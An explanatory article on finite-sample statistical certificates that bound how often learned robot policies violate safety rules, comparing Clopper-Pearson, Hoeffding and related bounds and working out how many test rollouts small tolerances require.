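# Finite-Sample Certificates on the Violation Probability of Learned Policies

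## What does a certificate on violation probability say?

A finite-sample certificate on violation probability is a statistical guarantee about how often an automated system breaks a safety rule. Testers run the system many times, count the runs in which it broke the rule, and use that count to compute an upper limit on its true failure rate. "Finite-sample" means that the guarantee holds for the number of runs they actually made, whereas many textbook error bars are approximations that become exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity. The method matters most for learned policies, which are typically neural networks with many numerical settings, and nobody can read a failure rate off those settings. The statistics are fairly old. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) applies statistical bounds to robots,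 including one from 1945.

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements and must not hit anyone. Its *policy* is the rule that picks each movement from the sensor readings, and it stays fixed during testing. One complete trip is an *episode*, which researchers call a *rollout* when they run it to collect data. A trip in which the robot hits someone is a *violation*. Trips vary by chance (who walks past, how wet the pavement is), so the policy has a *violation probability* p, the chance that a new trip is a violation. The testers don't know p, only the number of test trips, n, and how many of them were violations.

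The robot's owner chooses two numbers before the test. The *tolerance* ε is the largest violation probability the owner will accept, say 0.001, or one trip in a thousand. The *error rate* δ is the largest chance of a false certificate the owner will accept, often 0.05, and 1−δ is the *confidence*. A *certificate* is then a number U, computed from the n test trips, such that

Pr(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

for every n and whatever the value of p. The robot passes if U is at most ε. Under the binomial formula, which the next section derives, 3,000 trips without a violation give a U just under 0.001 at 95% confidence.

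### Future trips and past luck

The tolerance concerns trips still to come. If p is 0.001, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day will have about ten collisions a day, and the certificate will still be true. The error rate concerns the trips already made. Those trips involved particular pedestrians on particular days, so a dangerous robot could complete all 3,000 without a collision by luck. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for such guarantees, "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the confidence 1−δ over the collected data, and "approximately" to the remaining risk ε.

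In the formula above, p is fixed and U is random, because a different batch of test trips would have produced a different U. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues likewise point out that the data set is the only source of randomness in a closely related kind of guarantee.

Vincent and colleagues demonstrated this with the Ant, a simulated walking robot. They counted a rollout as a failure if the robot's torso left a set height range, and used 100 rollouts to compute an upper bound on the failure probability with δ = 0.2. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh rollouts and compared the bounds with the failure rate in a separate set of 10,000 rollouts. Some of the bounds fell below that rate, but no more than a fifth of them, as the theory requires. Someone with only one of these bounds could not have told whether it was too low.

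### What "95% confident" means

In "95% confident that p is at most 0.001", the 95% describes the procedure, which gives a bound U that is at least p in at least 95% of repeated tests. It is not the probability that p is at most 0.001 after a particular test. Once the test is over, U and p are both fixed numbers, and either p ≤ U or it isn't. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls this misreading the fundamental confidence fallacy.

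Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to illustrate the gap between a procedure's confidence level and the probability that a particular interval is right. The procedure measures a quantity twice and reports an interval containing every number if the first measurement is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The reported interval contains the true value in half of all repetitions, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it is right. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether a computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability. Morey and colleagues quote his answer, "obviously in the negative".

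The parameter δ limits the probability of *false acceptance*, the approval of a policy whose p exceeds ε. If a policy with p > ε passes, then U ≤ ε < p, so the certificate is false, which happens with probability at most δ. Vincent and colleagues prove this bound for a family of safety tests.

Suppose the rule for the delivery robot is "approve after 3,000 trips without a violation, otherwise reject". A policy with p = 0.0012, slightly too dangerous, passes with probability 0.9988³⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. A policy that hits someone once in a hundred trips passes less than once in a trillion tests. The error rate does not limit how often the test rejects a safe policy. A policy with p = 0.0001, ten times safer than the owner demands, still fails about 26% of the time.

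Nor does δ limit the share of unsafe policies among those that pass. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies come to the test, 990 of them with p = 0.0012 and ten with p = 0.0001. About 27 of the unsafe ones will pass, along with about seven of the safe ones. Nearly four in five approved policies are then unsafe, although the test wrongly approved fewer than 3% of the unsafe policies it met. (They are only slightly unsafe, which is some comfort.)

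To say how probable it is that *this* approved policy is safe, we need to know or assume what the candidates were like before testing. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a probability for the true value requires a prior distribution, and that the result is a Bayesian credible interval. For the robot, a prior that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely happens to give almost the same number, a 95.03% chance that p is at most 0.001 after 3,000 clean trips. But that prior also assumes, before any trips, a 50% chance that the robot hits someone on more than half of them, which few people would believe of a robot that was ready for testing.

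The misreading is common even among people who use or teach statistics. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers, and found misunderstandings in every group. Some of the questionnaires were unclear or marked a wrong answer as correct, so the exact error rates deserve little weight.

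### Why not limit the average cost?

The requirement p ≤ ε is a *chance constraint*. Most research on safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, instead assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour and limits the expected total cost over an episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning (2024)* attributes the popularity of this form to convenience, since the expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the expected reward. Lu and Yi (2026) add in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the expected-cost problem reduces to a linear program when the dynamics are known, but a chance constraint depends on the distribution over whole trajectories and generally breaks that structure.

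A limit on expected cost is convenient, but it can treat frequent small costs the same as rare large ones. Suppose one delivery robot passes a little too close to people on every trip, at a cost of 0.01 each time. Another keeps its distance on 99 trips out of 100 and hits someone on the remaining trip, at a cost of 1. Both have a mean cost of 0.01, so they satisfy the same limits on expected cost. If a trip counts as a violation when its cost exceeds 0.5, the first robot has p = 0 and the second has p = 0.01, ten times the tolerance.

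Real training runs produce this pattern. *Saute RL (2022)* compares training methods on a simulated car that has to reach a goal safely. With one method, the mean safety cost was 1.02. At least 90% of episodes had a safety cost of zero, while the worst 1% had a safety cost of 39 or more.

A strict enough cost limit can force p down. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that a mean cost of at most ε times the violation threshold keeps p at or below ε. For the two robots, the limit becomes 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which rules out the steady robot even though it never has a violation. Lu and Yi tested the effect of such a strict limit in a simulated power grid with a battery, where a violation meant too much accumulated overload on the lines and the tolerance was 0.15. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, their chance-constrained method returned a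 policy in 59 of 60 trials. The method with the strict limit on expected cost returned none at any sample size they tried, up to 10,000. With unlimited data the difference in performance was tiny (4.455 against 4.464), so the main drawback of the strict limit was how much data the method needed before it could return a policy.

If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the violation probability p.

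Papers in this area often phrase a chance constraint in terms borrowed from finance. The *value at risk* of the cost C at level 1−ε is the smallest number c such that an episode costs at most c with probability at least 1−ε. The *conditional value at risk* is the mean cost over the worst ε fraction of episodes. If ℓ is the cost above which an episode counts as a violation, then

VaR₁₋ε(C) ≤ ℓ  ⇔  Pr(C ≤ ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε  ⇔  Pr(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

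The left-hand equivalence holds because Pr(C ≤ c) never decreases as c grows, so c meets the 1−ε requirement exactly when it is at least the value at risk. The right-hand expression is p ≤ ε. A chance constraint is therefore a constraint on value at risk, and Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use the terms interchangeably in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They recommend chance constraints where failure is a well-defined event, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle.

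Value at risk ignores how large the costs beyond it are. For the erratic robot at ε = 0.01, value at risk is 0, because 99% of trips cost nothing, while conditional value at risk is 1. If the cost of a collision rises to 1,000, value at risk stays at 0 and conditional value at risk rises to 1,000. A limit of ℓ on conditional value at risk is therefore stricter than the chance constraint, and any policy that meets the limit also meets the constraint. The limit is harder to certify, though. Vincent and colleagues point out that bounding conditional value at risk, or the mean, requires a prior limit on the size or spread of costs, because an enormous cost too rare to appear in the sample could push the true value above any figure computed from the sample. A certificate on p needs no such limit, because a violation either happens or doesn't.

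### Training under a constraint is not a test

A policy needs a separate test even if its training algorithm is designed to enforce p ≤ ε. Such algorithms usually use a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight on cost. The algorithm maximises reward minus the weighted cost, raising the weight while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost falls below. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that this feedback oscillates and overshoots, so policies break the constraint during training. They damped it with methods from control engineering, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same problem. Chow and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, but that result describes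 training in the long run and gives no bound on p for the network obtained when training stops.

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks with a violation tolerance of 2%. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established method, settled at violation rates of 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Their more cautious method averaged 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but 8 of its 90 training runs ended above the limit. They also prove a worst-case bound on constraint violation during training, but it leaves out the error from estimating costs with a finite number of rollouts, which a certificate has to cover. Assuming normally distributed costs would have greatly understated the risk on one task, where a normal distribution with the right mean and spread predicted a violation probability of around one in a billion, about two million times below the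 observed rate.

Thomas and colleagues found something similar with a policy that sets insulin doses for a simulated diabetic patient. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Their alternative changed the dosing policy only when the data supported the change with confidence 1−δ, and in 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common. Their constraint was on an average rather than on p, but Lu and Yi apply the same kind of check to violation probabilities. One of their algorithms tests its final candidate on fresh trajectories and returns "UNRESOLVED" if the upper bound exceeds the tolerance.

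Such a test can be done without knowing how the policy was trained. Once the policy is fixed, each test trip has probability p of a violation. If the trips are independent and come from one distribution, the probability of any given number of violations depends only on n and p, not on the size of the network, the training algorithm or the number of sensors. Vincent and colleagues note that the policy could also come from a language model that plans tasks. Their guarantee requires the test conditions to match those in which the robot will work.

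### What the number leaves out

A bound on p is a bound on an average over trips, so it doesn't show which trips fail. A robot with p = 0.001 might have a small risk everywhere, or it might hit someone every time it goes down one street that accounts for a thousandth of its trips. Schnitzer and colleagues address part of this by certifying a different quantity, the probability that a policy performs well enough in a newly drawn environment. This requires sampling environments and then sampling rollouts in each one. In a toy example where a robot crosses a grid and its chance of slipping varies between environments, they drew 250 environments and ran 1,000 rollouts in each to get a certificate at 99% confidence. The certificate still doesn't identify the environments where the policy performs badly.

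The certificate also doesn't measure severity, since a bruised shin and a death each count as one violation. It doesn't cover harms left out of the definition of a violation either, so a robot certified never to hit anyone may still block wheelchair ramps. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

Finally, p describes trips as they ordinarily arise. Suppose a certain arrangement of cardboard boxes always makes the robot swerve into people but occurs by accident once in a million trips. The arrangement adds almost nothing to p, and 3,000 test trips will almost certainly not include it. But someone who discovers it can set it up on every trip and make the robot swerve into people each time.

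## How are rollouts turned into an upper bound on the failure rate?

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 test trips and violates its safety rule on ten of them. The observed rate is 1%, but p may be higher. If p were 0.012, ten or fewer violations would occur in about 35% of such tests, so the result gives little reason to exclude that value. With p = 0.02, ten or fewer would occur in only about 1% of tests. The standard upper bound on p, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and named after them, is the largest value that this comparison does not exclude.

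### Testing every value of p

The testers fix n before they start. If the episodes are i.i.d., the number of violations follows a binomial distribution. For a candidate value q of the violation probability, the chance of k or fewer violations in n episodes is

B(k; n, q) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

If this chance is below δ, the testers discard q, because a policy with that violation probability would rarely do so well. They keep every other value and report the largest:

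U = max{q : B(k; n, q) ≥ δ}.

When k is less than n, B falls continuously from 1 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1, so U is the value of q at which B equals δ. If every episode is a violation, U is 1. For ten violations in 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, U is 0.0169. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) shows that, when k is less than n, U is also the 1−δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which any spreadsheet can compute. In one of Scholz's examples, 12 events in 1,600 trials (an observed rate of 0.0075) give a 95% upper bound of 0.0121.

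Vincent and colleagues prove that U is a valid certificate. The certificate is false when U < p, which happens only if the testers discard the true value p because B(k; n, p) < δ. Let k* be the smallest count for which B(k*; n, p) ≥ δ. The testers discard p exactly when they see fewer than k* violations, which has probability B(k*−1; n, p). This is below δ by the definition of k*. The certificate is therefore false with probability below δ whatever p is, so the testers don't need to know p.

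Statisticians call the bound "exact" because its error rate never exceeds δ and comes arbitrarily close to δ for some values of p. For other values, the bound is more conservative than necessary. With 1,000 trips and 95% confidence, for example, the smallest possible U is about 0.003, so the certificate cannot be false for a robot whose p is below that value.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes the bound as an acceptance test for policies whose vendor doesn't reveal how they work. An episode fails if the policy exceeds a budget for unsafe behaviour or doesn't complete its task, and a policy passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. One policy for a simulated four-legged walker failed in 81 of 10,000 episodes, which gave an upper bound of 1.04%, so it passed. Another policy for the same walker failed in 99% of episodes, mostly because it exceeded the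 safety budget. *CORE-RL* sets the overall confidence at 90% but uses a higher confidence level for each bound, because it tests each policy under several noise settings.

The method also works for comparisons. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) studies how little robots can communicate without doing much worse than a reference team that shares everything. It tests both teams on the same fresh scenarios and applies one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds to the probability that only the limited-communication team succeeds and the probability that only the reference team succeeds. The limited-communication team passes if the bounds show that its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference team's.

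### A clean record and the rule of three

With no violations, B(0; n, q) is simply (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that n episodes in a row are safe. Setting this equal to δ gives

(1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, this bound is very close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Testers call this the *rule of three*. The owner who wants to show p ≤ 0.001 therefore needs about 3,000 trips without a violation. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. The rule applies only when there are no violations, and a single violation raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

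The walker policy that passed in *CORE-RL* never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes, which gave an upper bound of 0.04% on its rate of safety violations. All 81 of its failures came from not completing the task.

After n rollouts without a violation, some people take the failure rate to be 1/(n+1), supposing that the next rollout would have been the first violation. Scholz calculates that this is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

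### Chernoff, Hoeffding and Bernstein

The exact formula has no simple algebraic form when k is above zero, and it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers therefore often use inequalities that are easier to use in proofs or that also cover graded scores.

The *Chernoff bound* starts from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its mean. Let K be the random number of violations. For any λ > 0, K is at most k exactly when e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality and the independence of the episodes then give

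Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) (p e^(−λ) + 1 − p)ⁿ.

Since this holds for every λ, we can choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, works through the calculus, which gives, for k/n < p,

Pr(K ≤ k) ≤ exp(−n · KL(k/n ‖ p)), where KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

KL(a ‖ b) is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far a coin of bias a is from a coin of bias b. The upper bound on p is the largest q for which KL(k/n ‖ q) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. With no violations, KL(0 ‖ q) is −ln(1 − q), and the bound is again 1 − δ^(1/n). It is as tight as the exact binomial bound in this case because, as λ grows, e^(−λK) stays at 1 if K is zero and approaches 0 otherwise.

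*Hoeffding's inequality* replaces relative entropy with something simpler. As b moves away from a, KL(a ‖ b) changes at the rate (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is never more than 1/4, the size of that rate is at least 4|b − a|, and adding it up from a to b gives KL(a ‖ b) ≥ 2(b − a)². Putting this into the Chernoff bound, we get

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The formula also holds for the mean of any score between 0 and 1, with the average score in place of k/n.

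The *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the spread of the observed outcomes. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, begin with an older result, Bennett's inequality, in which the main error term is proportional to the true standard deviation of a single outcome. The testers don't know that standard deviation, so Maurer and Pontil prove that the sample standard deviation is unlikely to be much too small, and spend half of δ on that step. For violations, the result is

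p ≤ k/n + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V = k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)) is the sample variance. Of the factor 7/3 in the last term, 1/3 comes from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the uncertainty about the standard deviation.

For 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the four upper bounds are as follows.

| Bound | No violations | 10 violations | 500 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.0030 | 0.0169 | 0.526 |
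| Chernoff | 0.0030 | 0.0198 | 0.539 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0086 | 0.0272 | 0.552 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0387 | 0.0487 | 0.539 |

When no episode is a violation, Hoeffding's bound is thirteen times the exact one because its derivation uses b(1 − b) ≤ 1/4. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only at p = 1/2, but Hoeffding's formula allows for a variance of 1/4 regardless of the data. For a policy with p = 0.001, the variance is about 0.001, some 250 times smaller. When half the episodes are violations, 1/4 is about right, and Hoeffding's bound matches Chernoff's to three decimal places.

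Hoeffding's bound stays looser than the exact bound even with more data. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes, while the exact bound halves when n doubles if no violations are observed. To certify p ≤ 0.001 from a record with no violations, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million episodes instead of 3,000. The empirical Bernstein bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/n when there are no violations, but it is nearly three times as large as the exact bound. Software now computes the exact bound instantly, so there is no good reason to use either of the other two for counting violations. They are more useful for graded outcomes.

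*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) scores each real-robot trial between 0 and 1, so that partial completion of a task can count. It requires an interval that covers the true mean score with the chosen confidence at every finite n. The interval from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, so the paper also aims for a narrow interval.

### Why the usual error bars fail

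The error bars in most scientific papers come from the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normally distributed. For a proportion they give the *Wald interval*, whose upper end at 95% one-sided confidence is

k/n + 1.645 √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n).

This formula gives zero when the record contains no violations, because it estimates variation from the record and such a record shows none. A tester who relied on it could approve a robot for any tolerance after a single trip without a violation.

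Suppose p is 0.001 and the robot makes 1,000 trips. About 37% of such tests produce no violations, and in each of them the Wald bound is zero and therefore false, even though the nominal error rate is 5%. If p is 0.0001, the bound is false in 90% of tests. Langford rejects the method for this kind of reason, as do GS and colleagues, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against using it in general.

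Researchers agree less about what should replace the interval based on the central limit theorem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small benchmark results with known true success rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the *Wilson interval*, which calculates the variation from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary.

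Robotics researchers use both alternatives. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which studies robot policies generated with the help of language models, reports Wilson intervals from ten trials per task. For ten successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 0.72 to 1, while the exact interval would start at about 0.69. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) plots the Bayesian posterior for each policy's success rate.

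Bowyer and colleagues judged the intervals by their average performance over true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Few of those rates were close to 0 or 1, where safety testing happens. A certificate also has to hold at its stated confidence for every p, which the Wilson interval does not guarantee. After 1,000 clean trips, its one-sided 95% bound is 0.0027. A robot with p just above 0.0027 produces a clean record in 6.7% of tests, so the bound is false more often than the 5% allowed.

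The Bayesian bound comes much closer. Its beta distribution has parameters k+1 and n−k+1, so it equals the Clopper-Pearson bound with one imaginary safe episode added to the data. For a robot whose p is just above the bound from a record with no failures, the error rate is 6.6% with ten episodes and 5.02% with 1,000. Scholz prefers the Clopper-Pearson bound for accidents and other rare events, and treats its extra caution as a bonus. That seems right for certificates, because an owner who was promised an error rate of at most 5% needs that limit to hold for the policy being tested, and an average of 5% over many policies doesn't guarantee it.

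### From violations to costs

Sometimes each episode has a cost C, such as the force of the hardest contact, and the owner would like to know what cost the robot stays below on all but a fraction ε of trips. This is the value at risk at level 1−ε. To bound it, the testers sort the n costs from smallest, C₍₁₎, to largest, C₍ₙ₎, and report C₍ⱼ₎, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

B(j − 1; n, 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

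The reported cost is too low only if at least j of the n costs fall below the true value at risk. Each cost does so with probability at most 1−ε, so j is chosen to make the binomial probability of this at most δ. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and 3,000 trips, j is 3,000 and the bound is the worst cost observed. With fewer than 2,995 trips, no j satisfies the condition and the method gives no bound.

This is the Clopper-Pearson test in another form. Take n = 100, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, for which j is 75. The 75th-smallest cost is within a limit ℓ exactly when at most 25 costs exceed ℓ. If we count each episode whose cost exceeds ℓ as a violation, the exact bound U is below 0.3 with 25 violations and above 0.3 with 26. The two tests always accept and reject the same records, because "at least j safe episodes" and "at most n − j violations" describe the same event. The sorted version is convenient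 when the owner hasn't yet chosen ℓ. Vincent and colleagues point out that some earlier robotics work always reported the largest observed cost, which is valid but higher than necessary once n is large enough for a smaller j.

A bound on mean cost also needs a known cap on the cost of an episode, because the sample may not include a rare, very large cost. A disaster with probability 0.0001 per trip would be absent from 74% of tests with 3,000 trips, but if it costs M, it adds 0.0001 × M to the mean.

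If the testers know that no episode can cost more than c_max, they can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For δ up to 0.5, it guarantees with confidence 1−δ that the true share of costs at or below any level is nowhere more than g = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) lower than the share in the sample. The worst distribution consistent with this takes a fraction g of the probability away from the cheapest episodes and moves it to c_max. If j is now the smallest number with j/n ≥ g, the mean cost is at most

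g·c_max + (j/n − g)·C₍ⱼ₎ + (1/n) Σᵢ₌ⱼ₊₁ⁿ C₍ᵢ₎.

With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.2, g is about 0.09, so 9% of this bound's weight is on c_max, a cost that may never have occurred. The share is larger for conditional value at risk, which is the mean cost over the worst episodes. For the worst 30% of episodes, the same 9 percentage points make up almost a third of the weight. For the worst 0.1% at 95% confidence, the bound stays at c_max until n reaches about 1.5 million.

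A loose cap on the reward makes the bound nearly useless. In one of the *CORE-RL* tests, a policy's mean reward over 10,000 episodes was 26.45, but the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality was −273.54. That gap implies that the formula assumed a range of about 20,000 between the lowest and highest possible reward. In the same kind of test, the exact upper bound on the failure probability was 11.6%, compared with an observed failure rate of 10.9%.

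Testers can cap costs by clipping them, which means recording any cost above c_max as c_max. The bound then applies to the clipped cost, so it does not reflect how much worse than c_max a disaster is. Testers can instead assume that extreme costs become rare at least as fast as under a normal distribution, but they cannot confirm this from a sample when the events are too rare to appear in it.

### Checking the bounds in simulation

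The Ant experiment described earlier was one of four such checks that Vincent and colleagues ran in the MuJoCo physics engine. In the other three, they used the same δ and the same numbers of rollouts and repetitions to bound value at risk for the Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), mean cost for the Ant and conditional value at risk for the Swimmer. In all four, at least 80% of the bounds were high enough. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were fairly tight, but those on mean cost and conditional value at risk were loose.

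These results depend little on the robots. Each policy was a fixed sequence of actions lasting 20 time steps, and the simulated physics was deterministic, so all the randomness came from the starting position. The failure test used three times the usual starting noise because the Ant otherwise never failed. The experiment confirms that the formulas work when the rollouts are i.i.d., which the proofs already guarantee.

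They also checked how often the test approves unsafe policies. They generated 20 random policies for the Ant and required a violation probability of at most 0.3, again with δ = 0.2. They ran the test 1,000 times on each policy, with ten rollouts each time. The approval rates closely matched the binomial predictions, and no policy with p above 0.3 passed more than 20% of the time.

The test is slightly stricter than it needs to be. With ten rollouts, it approves a policy that has at most one violation, so a policy with p = 0.3 passes with probability 14.9%, below the permitted 20%. Allowing two violations would raise that to 38.3%. Because the number of violations is a whole number, no rule based on the count alone can reach exactly 20%.

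### A tighter bound that uses a random number

A tester can reach exactly 20% by sometimes approving a policy that has two violations. Statisticians have known this idea for decades, and *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Tests on real robots are slow, and researchers often run fewer than 50, so they have reason to get as much as possible from each one.

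Their method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. In terms of violations, the tester draws a number v uniformly between 0 and 1 and solves

B(k − 1; n, U) + v·Pr(K = k) = δ

for U, where Pr(K = k) is also calculated with violation probability U. Setting v = 1 gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, and any smaller v gives a lower one. In the example with ten rollouts, the tester now approves a policy with two violations whenever v is at most 0.217, and a policy with p = 0.3 passes exactly 20% of the time. No valid bound is less likely to lie above any given value greater than p. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the best available without the extra random number.

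To compare bounds, they calculate how far a lower bound on the success rate falls below the true rate on average, and take the worst case over all true rates. By this measure their bound is always tighter than Clopper-Pearson, but the difference is noticeable only for small n. When none of the n rollouts fails, their 95% upper bound on the failure rate averages about 2/n over the random draws, compared with 3/n for Clopper-Pearson. The difference is 0.02 with 50 rollouts and 0.001 with 1,000.

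One test of the bound used five simulated manipulation tasks in which the colours of objects or surroundings had been changed. For each task, 100 bounds were computed at 95% confidence, each from 40 rollouts. Depending on the task, between 90% and 97% of the bounds were correct. A valid procedure will get 90 or fewer of 100 bounds correct about 3% of the time, so one such result among five tasks is not alarming.

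On real hardware, a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 4 of 50 trials with another red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 when the added objects were not red. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 0.035 and 0.641. Clopper-Pearson gives about 0.028 and 0.64, so the random number raised the first bound slightly and barely changed the second.

The random draw behind this saving has considerable drawbacks for a safety certificate. Two testers with identical records can report different bounds, and a tester who dislikes the result can quietly draw v again, which invalidates the guarantee. After a clean record, the method also reports U = 0 whenever v is at most δ. At 95% confidence, one clean record in twenty would therefore produce a certificate that the robot never violates its constraint, even if the record consisted of a single trip.

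## How many rollouts does a small tolerance need?

Testers have to decide how many rollouts to pay for before they see any results. The simplest plan is to approve the policy if all n episodes are free of violations, and otherwise to reject it. An unsafe policy completes n clean episodes with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of approving one is at most δ if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, we get

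n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ)/ε.

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

| Tolerance ε | Episodes at 95% confidence | Episodes at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 690,773 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

The number of episodes depends much more on the tolerance ε than on the confidence parameter δ. Making δ fifty times smaller multiplies the number of episodes by 2.3, while making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. If the delivery robot's trips last 20 minutes, one robot can certify a tolerance of one in a thousand in about six weeks of continuous driving, but it would need 114 years to certify one in a million. Scholz notes that there is no established way to balance the two risks, so the owner has to choose both numbers.

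With Hoeffding's inequality, the required number of episodes is ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), which grows even faster as the tolerance ε shrinks. A tolerance of one in a thousand requires 1.5 million episodes, and a tolerance of one in a million requires 1.5 trillion.

### Could a better test need fewer episodes?

No deterministic rule that uses only the record of violations can need fewer episodes than the first formula requires, unless it rejects policies with no recorded violations. Such a rule would reject even a policy that never fails. Suppose instead that a rule approves a policy after n episodes without a violation. An unsafe policy with p just above ε completes n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches (1 − ε)ⁿ as p approaches ε. To keep the probability of approving any unsafe policy within δ, n must therefore satisfy the formula.

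A rule that includes a random draw can use fewer trips, but it isn't much use because it rejects too many safe robots. For example, the rule could approve a robot with probability 13.6% after 1,000 clean trips. A robot with p just above 0.001 completes 1,000 clean trips about 36.8% of the time, so it would pass about 5% of the time, as required. But a perfect robot would fail 86% of the time.

The argument assumes that the testers know nothing about p beforehand and learn only whether each episode was a violation. To use fewer episodes, they need something extra, such as earlier evidence about the policy or a way to make failures more frequent.

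### Good policies often fail the shortest test

The *power* of a test is the probability that it approves a policy that deserves to pass. A robot with p = 0.0001 passes the 2,995-trip test only about three quarters of the time. One with p = 0.0005, half the violation probability the owner allows, passes only about 22% of the time.

The owner can increase the power by allowing some violations and making the test longer to compensate. For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the binomial formula gives these options:

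| Violations allowed | Trips needed | Chance of passing if p = 0.0001 | Chance of passing if p = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | over 99.9% | 82% |

A policy whose violation probability is a tenth of the tolerance takes fairly few trips to certify, since it has a 92% chance of passing a test that allows one violation. If the violation probability is half the tolerance, the policy needs more than six times the minimum number of trips to have a good chance of passing.

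The testers have to choose a row of this table before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 clean trips but see a violation, so they extend the test to 4,740 trips, where the second row allows one. After a second violation they extend it to 6,290, and after a third to 7,750. Each row used alone has an error rate of 5%, but a robot with p just above 0.001 now has four chances to pass, and nearly 11% of such robots will. If the testers can extend the test indefinitely, the probability of passing approaches 100% for robots with p barely above the tolerance.

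Restarting the count after each violation is worse still, because any policy with p below 1 will eventually complete 2,995 clean trips in a row. A robot with p = 0.002 needs about 200,000 trips on average to do so, which a busy fleet could make fairly quickly.

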